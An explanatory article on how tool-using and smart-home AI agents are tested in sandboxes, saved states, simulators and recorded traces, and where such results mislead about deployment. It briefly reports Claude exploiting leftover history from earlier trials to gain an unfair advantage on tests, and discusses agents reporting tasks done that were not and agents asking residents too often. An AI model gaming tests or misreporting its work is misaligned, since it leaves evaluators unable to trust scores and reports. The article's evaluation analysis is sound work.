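# Sandbox and saved-state tests of tool-using and smart-home agents, and when their results mislead about deployment

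## What sandbox and saved-state tests are, and what a pass claims

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, together with the software that runs the loop. Its tools might search a database, send a message or turn on a lamp. Before a company releases an agent to customers, its engineers usually test it in a sandbox, a test environment meant to be isolated from real users, devices and services. Many of these tests start from a saved state, or snapshot, which is a stored copy of the environment that testers reload for every run. Testing without real users or live systems is called offline evaluation, and testing with them is called online evaluation.

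A smart-home agent's mistakes have physical results. Google Home's agent already operates blinds and lights on a single spoken command, and Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *SimVerity* that such agents are approved for release based on simulation.

In an invented example, a smart-home agent receives the request "Switch off the heater when everyone has left." Two people live in the home. The heater is plugged into a smart plug, a socket that software can turn on and off, and the system uses the residents' phones to detect who is home. At 8:00 a.m., one resident has already left, and the other will leave at 8:20.

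### The parts of a test

A tool call is a structured message in which the model names a tool and fills in its parameters, for instance a plug-switching tool with the values "heater" and "off". The surrounding software, often called the harness, carries out the call and returns the reply to the model, which then makes another call or stops. In *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025) break tool use into judging whether to call a tool, choosing the right one, and supplying the right parameters and values. In the heater request, the hard part is judging whether to act yet. An agent that switches the plug off at eight uses the right tool and values but acts too early, leaving a resident in the cold.

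The environment state is everything the agent's actions can read or change, which here includes the plug's setting, the phones' locations and the home's automation rules. After each run, the tester resets the environment to the saved state. Anything a careless reset leaves behind can distort later results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the history of code changes from earlier trials. In the heater home, a rule left over from yesterday's run would switch off the plug even if the agent did nothing.

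Each run produces a trace, a record of the messages, tool calls, tool replies and times. A grader then judges the run. The grader may be a fixed rule, a program, another language model or a person, and it may check the trace, the final environment state, or both. What the grader checks matters because an agent's report can differ from what happened. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying the flight is booked, but the outcome to check is whether the reservation exists in the database. The heater agent may likewise promise to take care of things without registering a rule.

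A verdict is usually pass or fail. Zhan and colleagues add a third, abstain, for runs where the evidence is missing or unreliable, as when a camera cannot tell a lit lamp from a dark one. Without this third verdict, a missing measurement could be counted as agreement.

### Four ways to judge the heater request

The simplest test compares the agent's calls with an answer key. The tester writes down the correct call in advance, and the grader passes any run whose calls match. Here, the correct call creates a rule that switches off the heater's plug once both phones are away. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) grades smart-home commands this way. The request, the description of the home and the list of correct calls stay the same for every agent, and no device has to respond.

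The key may be too narrow. An agent that checked the phones once a minute and switched off the plug itself at 8:21 would suit the residents just as well, but it would fail. In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) object that grading by matching calls penalises equivalent strategies, and that a matching call does not guarantee the intended change. Anthropic also advises testers to prefer grading what the agent produced over the path it took. But its sample test for a refund agent requires a call that verifies the customer's identity. That step is part of doing the job properly, and checking only the refund would not show that the agent had skipped it.

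A saved-state test with a check of the final state leaves the path aside. The tester loads the stored home, lets the agent work, and compares the home afterwards with the result that the request called for. Pysklo and colleagues do this with database records for office software. They copy every table before the run and again after it, and compute

ΔS = Diff(S_start, S_end),

the set of records that the run added, deleted or modified. If both residents have already gone in the saved state, a correct heater run produces one modification: the plug changes from on to off. If the agent has also switched off the freezer, a second modification appears and the grader can fail the run.

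In this method, the tester chooses a fixed starting state, and that choice determines which half of the request the test covers. If one resident is still at home, the agent should leave the heater on and add one rule. The grader can read the rule, but the run ends before anybody leaves, so the test doesn't show whether the rule will work.

To find that out, the tester needs time to pass. A simulator is a program that computes how the environment changes as the agent acts and time passes. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a smart home in steps of a tenth of a second and can run faster than real time. In a heater test of this kind, the agent registers its rule at 8:00 and the simulator moves the second phone out of the house at 8:20. The run passes if the grader finds the plug on at 8:10 and off at 8:21. A rule that names a device the home does not have might pass a quick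 check at 8:00 but would fail this test.

The simulator test fixes the starting state, the scripted departure and the equations that determine how rooms and devices respond. Those equations are the tester's own model of a home. If the simulated plug never misses a command, that is because the programmer wrote it that way, so it isn't evidence of how reliable real plugs are.

The fourth method regenerates one step in a recorded trace. Suppose an older agent handled the heater request in a real home last month. Its trace contains the request, a query about the phones, and the reply that one resident was still in. The tester discards everything after that reply and has the new agent produce the next step. The new agent passes if it sets a rule that waits for the second resident to leave, and fails if it switches the heater off immediately. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by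 simulating deployment* (2026) describes a similar method, used at large scale, that regenerates responses in recent conversations with real users.

Everything before the cut stays fixed, including replies to calls that the new agent might never have made. If the agent tends to query the wrong phones, it has no opportunity to do so in this test. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that supplied histories let testers assess an agent's decisions, but do not by themselves measure how its actions change what it observes later.

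### Why testers hold so much fixed

Researchers use sandboxes partly because, as Seo and colleagues note, a physical test home is expensive, repeating experiments across many configurations is impractical, and waiting in real time for scheduled actions makes large-scale evaluation infeasible. A thousand heater trials with a twenty-minute wait in each would occupy one house for almost two weeks.

Safety is another reason to use these tests. A heater left running in an empty house is a fire risk, and Zhan and colleagues ran their physical measurements on lamps and other devices whose failures do no harm. Software agents can also cause damage, since a regenerated tool call could delete a real file. When OpenAI extended its method to coding agents, it had a second language model imitate the tools' replies because it considered real tool access during these reruns difficult and potentially dangerous.

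Repeatability matters because language models vary from run to run. If the home varied too, a tester who saw a pass one day and a failure the next would struggle to tell whether the model's behavior or the home had changed. Pysklo and colleagues point out that live services have this problem, and they address it by starting every run from an identical snapshot.

The same control makes comparisons fair. Zhu and colleagues compare it to a wind tunnel, where engineers test two airfoils under matched flow and mounting. Matching the conditions makes the measurements easy to interpret, but there is no guarantee that they will hold under untested conditions. Zhu and colleagues accept that a sandbox may omit some of what happens in deployment, and treat controlled and live evaluation as complementary. That seems right, provided that people reading a score know which kind of evaluation produced it.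 Anthropic lists false confidence among the drawbacks of automated tests that don't match real patterns of use.

### Three claims that a pass may have to support

A reader who sees "pass" beside the heater request may conclude that the agent can do this task, that agent A is better than agent B, or that this agent is safe to deploy here. Each conclusion needs different evidence. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) adopts the principle from educational and psychological testing that validity is a property of a particular interpretation and use of a score, rather than of the test itself.

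One pass shows only that the agent did the task once. Suppose it succeeds with probability p on each try and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in k tries, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all k tries succeed, called pass^k, is p^k. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time would have a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 42%. For a heater that must switch off every weekday, pass^k is the relevant figure, and Mohammadi and colleagues also treat it as the better measure of consistency where failures have serious consequences.

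It can also be unclear what "this task" covers. Reynolds argues that many descriptions can fit the same successful results and still imply different behavior in the next case. Suppose the heater agent passes a hundred tests in which every resident carries a phone. The results fit both "switches off the heater when the home is empty" and "switches off the heater when the phones are away". If the residents are out with their phones while a visiting grandmother without one is asleep upstairs, the agent would leave the heater on under the first description but switch it off under the second. Another hundred tests of the same design would not show which description is correct.

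Agents need to be compared under matched conditions. Zhu and colleagues consider two models that score 62 and 58 on one benchmark. If both ran in the same harness, with the same environment, grader and budget, the gap supports a claim about the models under that setup. If each ran in a harness tuned for it, the gap compares two complete systems, and may be due to the software around the models. Neither result is strong evidence of absolute quality, since agent A can beat agent B on the heater request while both fail it too often to be useful. Even after a fair comparison in one sandbox, the ranking can change with a different harness or environment.

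"Safe to ship here" is the broadest claim. It depends on the particular plug, the wireless network and the habits of the people in the home, as well as on how much harm a failure would do and how likely someone is to notice it in time. An agent that asks for confirmation before each switch-off might be slower than another agent and still be the better one to ship. An agent can also be harmless in a given home because a thermostat cuts the heater's power anyway, so its safety there is not evidence that it can do the task.

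It is tempting to reach the shipping claim by adding up smaller results. The agent passed in the simulator, the manufacturer tested the plug, so the heater will go off. Reynolds gives the reason for caution in a short formula,

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁),

where Warr(C) means that the evidence is good enough for inference C. Two inferences can each have adequate support while the chain made from them does not, because the place where one study stops may not be the place where the next begins. In the heater case the simulator test stops at a record that reads "off". The manufacturer's test begins with a plug that has received a command. No study has examined whether the command arrives through this home's walls. Reynolds' real example comes from legal research, where vendors advertised tools as free of hallucination (invented content) on the strength of how they had built them, and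 a later evaluation measured hallucination on more than 17% of queries.

### False clearance and false block

Setting the test verdict against what happens in deployment gives four possibilities.

| | The agent succeeds in deployment | The agent fails in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Test verdict: pass** | Correct clearance. The heater goes off after the last departure, as it did in the test. | False clearance. The simulated plug went off; the real one missed the command and the heater runs all day. |
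| **Test verdict: fail** | False block. The agent's method differed from the answer key but would have worked in the home. | Correct block. The agent switched off the heater with a resident still inside, and would do so again. |

Zhan and colleagues call a test pass that fails in deployment a false clearance, and they define False Clearance Risk as the share of passes that fail this way. Both terms apply to one stated property under stated conditions. In five trials of their pilot study, an agent switched off a lamp and the check followed a tenth of a second later. The simulator passed all five, but a camera on the real lamp still recorded light each time. The same five trials passed once the lamp had settled. The simulator's passes were therefore false clearances for "off within a tenth of a second" but correct for "off in the end". For a heater, residents probably care about whether it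 is off in the end.

Errors against the agent can be just as large. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. One fault was that the grader rejected the answer 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. After Anthropic fixed this and other problems and ran the model in a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. A 60% threshold for release would have blocked the model largely because of faults in the test. The case does not strictly prove a false block, though, because nobody had deployed the model on those tasks.

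A stricter test can let fewer bad agents through but block more good ones. A tester who checks the plug at exactly 8:20 will catch slow rules, but will also fail a sensible rule that waits two minutes in case somebody has come back for their keys. False blocks are also harder to discover. An agent that passes is used in real homes, where its failures can show up, but an agent that fails is normally not deployed, so nobody learns how it would have done.

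## How smart-home benchmarks reach a verdict

Published smart-home benchmarks differ mainly in how much of a home they model. The simplest offer only a written description of the rooms and devices. Others store device settings that the agent can change, and the most detailed also compute how the air and light in each room change over time. Each addition lets graders check something they would otherwise have to assume.

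### Grading what the agent writes

*HomeBench* uses a simple design, matching the agent's calls against an answer key. Such tests are easy to produce in bulk. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, lists 170,000 examples for HomeBench, 600 for SimuHome, and 1,100 for itself.

HomeBench also includes invalid requests. If a resident wants the bathroom heater off and the bathroom has no heater, the agent should leave every device alone. A test with only valid requests would never catch an agent that switches off the bedroom heater instead. Seo and colleagues saw this kind of mistake in their own tests. When a user wanted the kitchen warmer but the kitchen had no heat pump, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 operated the one in the living room.

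*PersonalHomeBench* (Bharadwaj, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the residents in much more detail. It includes 1,100 generated households with personal histories and preferences, and control interfaces for more than 40 appliances, written from LG's and Samsung's public documentation. Some of its questions come in pairs. One version changes a fact that should alter the answer, such as the date when the question is about someone's age, and the other changes an irrelevant fact, such as what the person is wearing. An agent that relies on the wrong detail will tend to fail one of the two.

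In another task, the agent writes a plan of appliance actions for a situation in the home. The plan's validity score is the share of steps with correct tool or feature names and well-formed arguments. A plan that turns up the heating for somebody with heatstroke could still get full marks, so Bharadwaj and colleagues add a second measure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro plays the members of the household and ranks the plans of eleven models. A model's win rate is the share of cases in which its plan comes first. The win rates add up to 100%, so some model will do well even if every plan is poor, and Bharadwaj and colleagues caution that win rate does not measure absolute quality.

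### Changing a stored home

For *SAGE*, Rivkin, Hogan and colleagues (2023) set up two televisions, a refrigerator, a dishwasher and four lights on Samsung's SmartThings platform and saved the state of each. The tests use these saved states instead of the physical devices. Each of the 50 tasks modifies the saved state, loads memories of the user's earlier requests and gives the agent a command. After the run, test code checks whether the device states changed as they should. If the command was a question, a language model checks whether the answer contains a particular fact that the agent was unlikely to guess.

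With GPT-4, the agent passed about 75% of the tasks, averaged over three runs of each. Rivkin and colleagues wrote ten more tasks after they finished developing the agent, to check that they had not tuned its prompts to the first fifty. This was sensible, but ten tasks can reveal only a large drop in the pass rate.

Rivkin and colleagues disabled the tool that lets the agent ask the user a question so that the tests could run without people. The GPT-4 agent failed nine tasks in all three runs, and in six of them it had misunderstood a vague command. A deployed agent could have asked what the user meant, so some of these failures may not have happened in deployment. The researchers also found that an agent with the question tool can become overcautious and use it too often. Because the tool was disabled, the test cannot show how often the agent would have bothered a resident.

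*SMH-Bench* uses a simulator called HomeEnv, whose devices carry out valid commands and reject invalid ones. Each command has a short piece of code that writes the new value into the home's record, so "turn on" sets the device's state to "on". A valid command therefore always takes effect immediately.

OpenAI's GPT-5 writes a request and then a reference solution. The same simulator, HomeEnv, replays the solution, and the resulting changes become the answer key. In one example, the user wants living-room lights above 80% brightness set to 40%. Two lights qualify, at 85% and 90%, so the key records both at 40%. Every device outside the key must stay unchanged.

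The answer key is still based on the result of one solution. For the remark "I am going to rest for a while", the listed target is a device playing light music with the sound on. Many people would rather have the lights lowered, but an agent that did so would miss the target. The benchmark does allow clarifying questions in vague cases, and GPT-5 judges whether they were appropriate.

*SMH-Bench* runs every model in two modes. In the one-shot mode, the prompt summarizes the whole home, and the model writes all its actions or its answer in a single response. In the tool-using mode, the agent starts with basic information, such as lists of rooms and devices, and has to look up the rest. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 61.3% of the ambiguous requests in one shot and 91.3% with tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did worse with tools on automation rules, dropping from 65.3% in one shot to 49.3%. *SMH-Bench*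 attributes such losses to mistakes that build up over several steps.

Both figures for GPT-5.4 come from the same tasks and homes but in different modes, so a claim about its skill at automation is incomplete without the mode. *SMH-Bench* describes the tool-using mode as closer to deployment. That is probably right for large homes, but a product that puts the full state of a small flat into every prompt would be closer to the one-shot test.

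The size of the home also affects the pass rate. In one-shot mode, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 95.3% of tasks in simple homes, which have five or six devices on average, and 83.8% in the complex setting. All 220 complex tasks use the same 135-device home, so any peculiarity of that home affects all of them.

*HomeFlow* (2026), also from Midea, used HomeEnv to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, first on successful simulated runs and then by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for meeting conditions HomeEnv could check. On a benchmark of 1,678 tasks in HomeEnv, the model's score rose from 31.9% to 87.0%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5 scored 85.8%, about twenty tasks fewer.

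Unlike GPT-5.5, the trained model had practised in the simulator that graded it. GPT-5.5 passed only 72.8% of plain single commands but 90.2% of requests involving several devices, which are meant to be harder. In *SMH-Bench*, which also uses HomeEnv, GPT-5.4 had passed 91% to 94% of plain commands. GPT-5.5 may have lost points because of this test's conventions, though the scores alone cannot confirm this. *HomeFlow* shows that a small model can become very good at operating HomeEnv. The paper lists response delays and sensor drift among its limitations, and a model would have to cope with both in a real home.

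### Letting simulated time pass

When an agent sends a command to a heater, HomeEnv changes only the heater, while SimuHome also changes the room around it. On each 0.1-second tick, SimuHome moves running appliances such as washing machines through their cycles, updates the air and light in every room, and starts any scheduled commands that are due.

Temperature, humidity and fine dust follow the same two-step rule. If x[n] is the value at tick n, the simulator first adds the effects of all the devices in the room,

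x̃[n+1] = x[n] + Σ Δxᵢ[n],

and then pulls the result towards the room's baseline b,

x[n+1] = x̃[n+1] + α Δt (b − x̃[n+1]),

where Δt is the length of a tick and α sets the strength of the pull. Because the effects add up, two air conditioners cool a room faster than one. With the default constants, and all devices off, half of any gap to the baseline closes in about 58 minutes for temperature, 69 seconds for humidity and 7 seconds for dust. Light has no such memory. The simulator recomputes it at each tick as the natural light plus up to 500 lux per lamp.

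The simulated room can lose half its excess dust in seven seconds, which few real rooms would do. Seo and colleagues describe the equations as a simplified model for evaluating agents rather than an accurate physical simulation. They are enough to test whether an agent understands that a room cools gradually, but not to predict when a real bedroom will reach 20 degrees.

The 17 device types follow Matter, an industry standard for how smart-home devices describe themselves and receive commands. The simulator enforces the order of operations, so an agent has to switch on an air purifier before it can set the fan speed. It leaves out the parts of Matter that handle secure transport and adding devices to a network.

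The benchmark has 600 episodes, each with one starting home and one request. The requests fall into six types: questions about the home, implicit requests ("It feels sticky"), explicit device control, and three kinds of scheduling. Each type has a feasible and an infeasible version, which gives twelve categories of 50 episodes each.

### One scheduling request from seed to verdict

In one of these episodes, a resident folding laundry wants the living-room air purifier to turn on at 40% fan speed and the utility-room heat pump to switch to heating mode 20 minutes after the washing machine finishes.

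By this point, a program has built the home. It starts with all devices off and runs several rounds of random commands in an order the devices permit, such as turning on a washing machine before starting its cycle. A seed, a number that makes random choices repeatable, determines the commands. The simulator then moves time forward so that the devices affect the rooms, and saves the result as the starting state. In this episode, the washing machine has 59 minutes left to run.

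The program next produces the goal: at minute 79, the purifier is on at 40% and the heat pump is in heating mode. A language model, GPT-5 mini, then writes a request that matches this goal. Two graduate students reviewed every request in the benchmark and corrected any that did not match its goal.

An agent that handles the request well lists the devices in both rooms, reads the washing machine's remaining time, checks the clock and adds 59 and 20 minutes. It then calls the scheduling tool with a clock time and an ordered list of commands. The tool confirms that it has registered the schedule but does not check whether the commands will work. If the agent has put the fan-speed command before the power command, the step can fail at minute 79 without the agent receiving an error message.

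Once the agent has finished, the simulator jumps ahead to minute 79 and the grader compares the devices' states with the goal. The grader also searches the trace for two required calls, one listing the living room's devices and one listing the utility room's. The agent passes only if the states match the goal and the trace contains both calls.

Seo and colleagues require the agent to make calls that look up the home's layout, so that it cannot succeed by guessing. But an agent that remembered the layout from the day before could skip those calls, leave the home exactly as the resident wanted, and still fail.

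An agent can also meet the goal without doing the task correctly. The goal specifies the home's state only at minute 79, so an agent that ignored the washing machine and switched everything on immediately would pass. Another episode in the benchmark avoids this problem by requiring the dryer to be stopped at minute 99 and running at minute 100.

In the infeasible version of the laundry request, the user wants the devices turned on exactly 20 minutes after the wash ends and also at 12:36 p.m., but the two times do not match. The final state of the home cannot show whether the agent explained the conflict, so a language model reads the agent's reasoning and reply. It passes the episode if the agent recognised the conflict and either refused or asked for clarification. The model votes three times on each episode, and the majority decides.

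On a sample of 70 episodes, the judge's agreement with human graders had a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, a measure that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Seo and colleagues also reviewed the 155 runs that the judge had marked as failures and found five wrong verdicts. Because this review covered only failed runs, only the 70-episode sample could reveal runs that the judge had wrongly passed.

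The standard for a pass also varies between categories. For explicit control, each setting has to match exactly, so a fan at 39% fails when the goal is 40%. For implicit requests, the room only has to change in the right direction. A dehumidifier that barely lowers the humidity would satisfy "It feels sticky".

### What the scores leave out

Seo and colleagues tested 18 models, all from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5.1, which reasons at length before answering, had the best results overall, and GPT-4.1 was the best of the models that answer without extended reasoning.

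| Type of request | GPT-4.1 passes, feasible / infeasible | GPT-5.1 passes, feasible / infeasible | Average time for feasible requests, GPT-4.1 / GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the home | 98% / 82% | 100% / 94% | 8 s / 36 s |
| Implicit request | 44% / 44% | 80% / 50% | 24 s / 109 s |
| Explicit device control | 84% / 88% | 86% / 92% | 23 s / 79 s |
| Action at a set time | 50% / 12% | 60% / 100% | 27 s / 121 s |
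| Action after an event | 46% / 34% | 72% / 92% | 29 s / 135 s |
| Coordinating several devices | 34% / 32% | 56% / 44% | 30 s / 113 s |

Each percentage is based on 50 episodes, so one episode changes it by two points. Near 50%, the standard error is about seven points, so small gaps in the table mean little. The change from 12% to 100% on contradictory times is too large to be sampling error. GPT-4.1 failed 44 of those episodes, and in 40 of the failures it did not detect the contradiction.

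The pass rates don't measure speed. GPT-5.1 took 79 seconds on average for explicit commands such as setting a fan speed, and more than 100 seconds in five of the twelve categories. Seo and colleagues think even GPT-4.1's delays of up to 30 seconds would be a problem in a home.

Success also depends on the simulator's error messages. In over 40% of the successful runs on explicit device control, the agent first made an invalid call and then recovered. For example, it might try to set the speed of a fan that was off, read the error, switch the fan on and try again. The grader is right to pass such a run, but the same agent could fail with a real device that silently ignored bad commands. Some real platforms do return useful errors. Rivkin and colleagues report that their agent could often correct a faulty SmartThings request after reading the error text.

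Scheduled commands give the agent no such help. To test how much this matters, Seo and colleagues took the 85 feasible scheduling episodes that GPT-4.1 had failed and prompted the model every five minutes to review its schedule and inspect the home. It repaired seven of them, compared with 52 when a simulated user told it that the device was not in the expected state. Much of the difficulty seems to lie in detecting the failure, since the model could usually fix the problem once told. Seo and colleagues treat the second result as an upper limit because a real home has no perfect detector of failed schedules, and a resident who might notice a cold room could be at work.

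### When the grader reads the home

GPT-4.1 scored 44% on feasible implicit requests, while the smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored 62%. The difference came from a setting on dimmable lights. A command to change the brightness can include a transition time, which GPT-4.1 set to two or three seconds to change the light gradually and GPT-4.1-mini set to zero. The grader checked the state of the home as soon as the agent finished, before GPT-4.1's lights had reached their new level.

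When Seo and colleagues waited three seconds before grading, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 44% to 62%, or nine more passes out of 50. This removed the gap between the two models.

They read the home's state immediately because their prompt specified immediate changes, no user had requested a gradual one, and a longer wait would let other changes in the home disturb the reading. The nine failures are fair if the test measures whether the agent follows its instructions exactly, but they are errors in the test if it measures whether the room ends up bright enough. A resident who has complained about a dark room would hardly mind a light that takes three seconds to brighten.

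If a home is still changing after the agent's last command, the verdict depends on when the grader checks it. The grader passes the run if the home's state satisfies the request at that moment. For example, if a light takes time to reach its target, the run fails any check made until the light gets there and passes after that. Two graders with the same goal can therefore reach different verdicts on the same run because they check at different times.

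An early reading can also favour the agent. This happened in Zhan and colleagues' pilot study, where the simulated lamp responded faster than the real one.

Waiting longer only partly solves the problem. In SimuHome, the dust level moves halfway back to its baseline within seven seconds of the devices turning off, so a tester who reads it late can credit or blame the agent for a change it didn't cause. It would be safer to read the state repeatedly and record when the goal was first met and whether it stayed met. The tester still has to decide in advance how long a resident would be willing to wait, and should report that time with the score.

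### Newer models and reuse of the simulator

*OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reuses SimuHome's simulator but also gives the agent an image or video of the room and a spatial audio recording. For example, the user may point at a lamp and say "Turn that off". The agent must declare which device the user meant before it can finish. The grader scores this choice separately from the final result, so a tester can see whether an agent picked the wrong lamp or picked the right one and operated it badly.

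Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model tested, identified the device in 95.3% of episodes when the user named it and in 76.4% when the user pointed to it. It reached the goal in 73.4% of all episodes. Human participants identified the device in 94.8% of episodes but reached the goal in only 82.3%. People evidently found completing the task harder than understanding the request, so some of the models' failures may also come from the tools or the grading.

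Jung and colleagues describe 272 of their 1,632 episodes as real-world. For these, five people acted out requests in five indoor settings while a camera and a microphone recorded them. The agent still operates simulated devices, so a good score on these episodes is evidence that it can interpret real gestures and voices, but not that real devices would respond to its commands.

Newer models' scores on these benchmarks cannot be compared directly with GPT-5.1's on SimuHome, because the tasks, tools and graders differ. Automation still appears difficult, however. None of the 13 models in *SMH-Bench* passed more than 71% of its automation tasks in either mode, even though the best averaged over 85% across all tasks. *HomeFlow*'s benchmark has no automation category, so its 87% does not measure that ability.

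### What none of them models

None of these benchmarks grades a run against a measurement of a physical device. SAGE's tests start from the saved settings of real devices, and *OmniSmartHome* includes recordings of real rooms, but both graders check stored or simulated device states.

The simulators also omit much of what can go wrong between a command and its effect. HomeEnv and SimuHome do not model a wireless network that loses a message, a plug that reports "off" while its relay is stuck, or a sensor whose readings slowly drift. SimuHome's default model also leaves out heat lost through an open window and circuit breakers that trip when too many appliances run at once. Seo and colleagues describe how a developer could add both.

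These omissions matter most when the command and the grader use the same record, as they do in HomeEnv. The test can detect that an agent chose the wrong heater, but not that a heater stayed on after it was told to turn off.

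## What saved states and recorded runs leave out

A simulator that modelled stuck relays and lost messages would still start every test with the home in the same state. The heater agent would start at 8:00 a.m. with the same residents and rules, however many runs had come before. In a real home, changes from the first day carry over to the second.

### What a reset removes

A rule left over from an earlier request contaminates a test, but an agent in a real home has to deal with such rules. Suppose a resident asks in October for the heater to go off when everyone has left. In December, a guest without a phone is staying, and the resident asks for the heater to stay on all day. If the agent adds a second rule without finding the first, the two will conflict. A tester who resets the home between the requests could pass the agent on both.

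Some of the changes an agent leaves behind are hard to see. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that organizes a folder as requested but overwrites files the user wanted to keep. It also notes that a hidden settings file can change while the screen looks the same. A reset undoes these changes before anyone notices them.

Homes also change for reasons unrelated to the agent's mistakes. Residents change their minds about what they want automated, and a plug that worked in spring may start dropping commands in autumn. If somebody moves the heater to another socket, the agent's notes about the home become out of date.

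Resets also affect how well a pass rate predicts repeated use. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 42% chance of three successes in a row if the tries are independent. Without resets, one bad rule can spoil every morning until somebody deletes it. If a quarter of homes have a rule that keeps the heater from ever turning off on time, and the rest run perfectly, average success is still 75%, but the share of homes with three good mornings in a row is also 75% rather than 42%.

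Resetting can also make an agent look worse than it is. An agent that learns a household's habits loses that knowledge at each reset, so each test measures it as if it were newly installed. *SAGE*'s tests partly avoid this by loading memories of the user's earlier requests.

### A simulated home without resets

*DomusMind* (Xu, Wan and Xue, 2026) runs a simulated home continuously in one-hour steps and introduces changes, called drift, along the way. Preference drift alters the resident's tolerance for automation and sensitivity about privacy. Tool drift makes devices respond more slowly and fail or go offline more often.

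At each step the simulator may propose one action, such as turning on a light or unlocking the door when the bell rings. The agent can carry it out, ask the resident first, delay, or do nothing. A hidden profile of the resident determines how likely they are to approve. Let y = 1 if the resident would approve, x = 1 if the agent goes ahead, and e = 1 if the device obeys. The step succeeds if

(y = 0 and x = 0) or (y = 1, x = 1 and e = 1),

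and fails otherwise.

Xu and colleagues compared four policies under strong drift. One follows a fixed rule and asks roughly a quarter of the time. Another learns the resident's preferences only during a calibration period. A third keeps learning and asks when it is unsure, and the fourth, an "oracle", can read the hidden profile directly. The table gives the average success rate just before and after the drift began.

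| Policy | Preference drift | Tool drift | Both | Proposals on which it asks, both drifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 65% → 36% | 59% → 54% | 65% → 40% | 25% |
| Learns once | 69% → 26% | 58% → 48% | 69% → 25% | 19% |
| Keeps learning | 80% → 80% | 78% → 57% | 80% → 45% | 90% |
| Oracle | 55% → 43% | 51% → 26% | 55% → 43% | 44% |

The policy that learns once is like a product that engineers tune before release and then leave alone. A tester who kept restoring the original household would keep measuring about 69% and never see the fall to 25%.

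The oracle does worse than the policy that keeps learning because a resident's general preferences do not determine whether they will approve a particular action, while asking them reveals whether they will. Under the success rule, an agent that asked about everything would fail only when the resident said yes and the device then failed. The learning policy comes close to this when both kinds of drift occur, because it asks about nine in ten proposals. Many residents would find that exhausting, so Xu and colleagues plot success against the rate of questions to let a developer choose how much interruption to accept.

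Asking also prevented harm. With both kinds of drift, the learning policy took a sensitive action that the resident would have refused, such as unlocking a door, about 0.5 times per 100 sensitive proposals, compared with about 14.5 for the oracle.

The size of these drops depends on how severe the researchers made the drift, and Xu and colleagues call the benchmark a controlled stress test rather than a calibrated copy of a home. The results also vary widely between runs. For example, with both kinds of drift, the learning policy took an average of 130 steps to recover, with a standard deviation of 122. The four policies only decide whether to act on a proposal. An agent that also interprets requests and writes its own rules has more ways to leave problems behind.

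### Rebuilding a starting state from a trace

A tester can make a saved state more realistic by taking it from real use. Usually, though, nobody took a snapshot when the user made the request, so the tester has only the trace, which shows the files the agent opened and the replies it received.

In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) rebuild starting states for coding agents from recorded traces. They sampled 20,000 anonymized traces from June and July 2026 and narrowed them to 129 tasks. A public benchmark might replace the user's own files with a tidy project, which can change how much work the same request involves.

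Language-model agents use the trace to rebuild the environment as it was before the session. They restore files whose contents appear in the trace, remove files created during the session, and undo edits made during it. When the trace shows only part of what they need, they infer the rest or look for it in verified public sources. They also work out which software the user already had and which the original agent installed.

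To check the result, they replay the recorded tool calls in order. Another model compares each new reply with the recorded one and gives it a score mₜ between 0 and 1. The replay score is the average over the n calls scored,

ReplayScore = (1/n) Σ mₜ.

A low score on one call may mean that a file or package is missing. The agents fix the problem and replay the trace again, and people check the final version. Shi and colleagues report a mean replay score of 0.9175 and a workspace acceptance rate of 82.6%.

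An average of about 0.92 can include serious failures. A trace of 50 calls with 46 perfect replies and four complete failures would average 0.92, and one of those failures might be on the call that runs the user's program.

The score also covers only what the original agent touched. If the user's folder contained an old settings file that the agent never opened, the rebuilt folder could lack that file and still get a perfect replay score. A new agent that looks for the file would then face a problem the user never had. Careful agents will run into such gaps more often because they look at more of the workspace before acting. The same would happen in the heater home if the old trace included the phones and the heater's plug but not the freezer on the next socket.

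### Scoring each action against a recording

Some testers keep the recording and ask the new agent what it would do at each point, without rebuilding the environment. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a dataset for this purpose called HyperTrack, described in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*. It contains over 16,000 tasks that people carried out in more than 650 Chinese phone apps.

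At each step, the model receives the request, the history so far and a recorded screenshot, and it proposes an action. A tap counts as correct if it lands inside the box that an annotator drew around the right button. Typed text must match the recording exactly.

Suppose the recorded person opened "Settings" at step three, but the model taps "Messages". The model loses a point, and the test continues with the recorded screen for step four, which is inside Settings. On a real phone, the model would be in Messages and would have to detect the mistake and go back. The test doesn't measure whether it can do this, because every step starts from a screen that a competent person had already reached.

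Qu and colleagues list two assumptions behind scoring models on recorded runs. The first is that the screens are fixed and the model stays on the recorded path. The second concerns the history given to the model, which comes from someone else's actions and may omit the model's own reasoning.

### From step accuracy to whole runs

A high score per step can go with a low success rate for whole tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent, and any error ruins the run, then the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. For 95% accuracy over 20 steps,

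0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and errors are independent, it would finish about 77% of tasks with 5.1 steps, the average length in the phone dataset HyperTrack. At the same accuracy, it would finish about 46% of tasks with 15.3 steps, the average in GUI Odyssey, another phone dataset. To finish 90% of 20-step tasks, an agent would need to get each step right 99.5% of the time.

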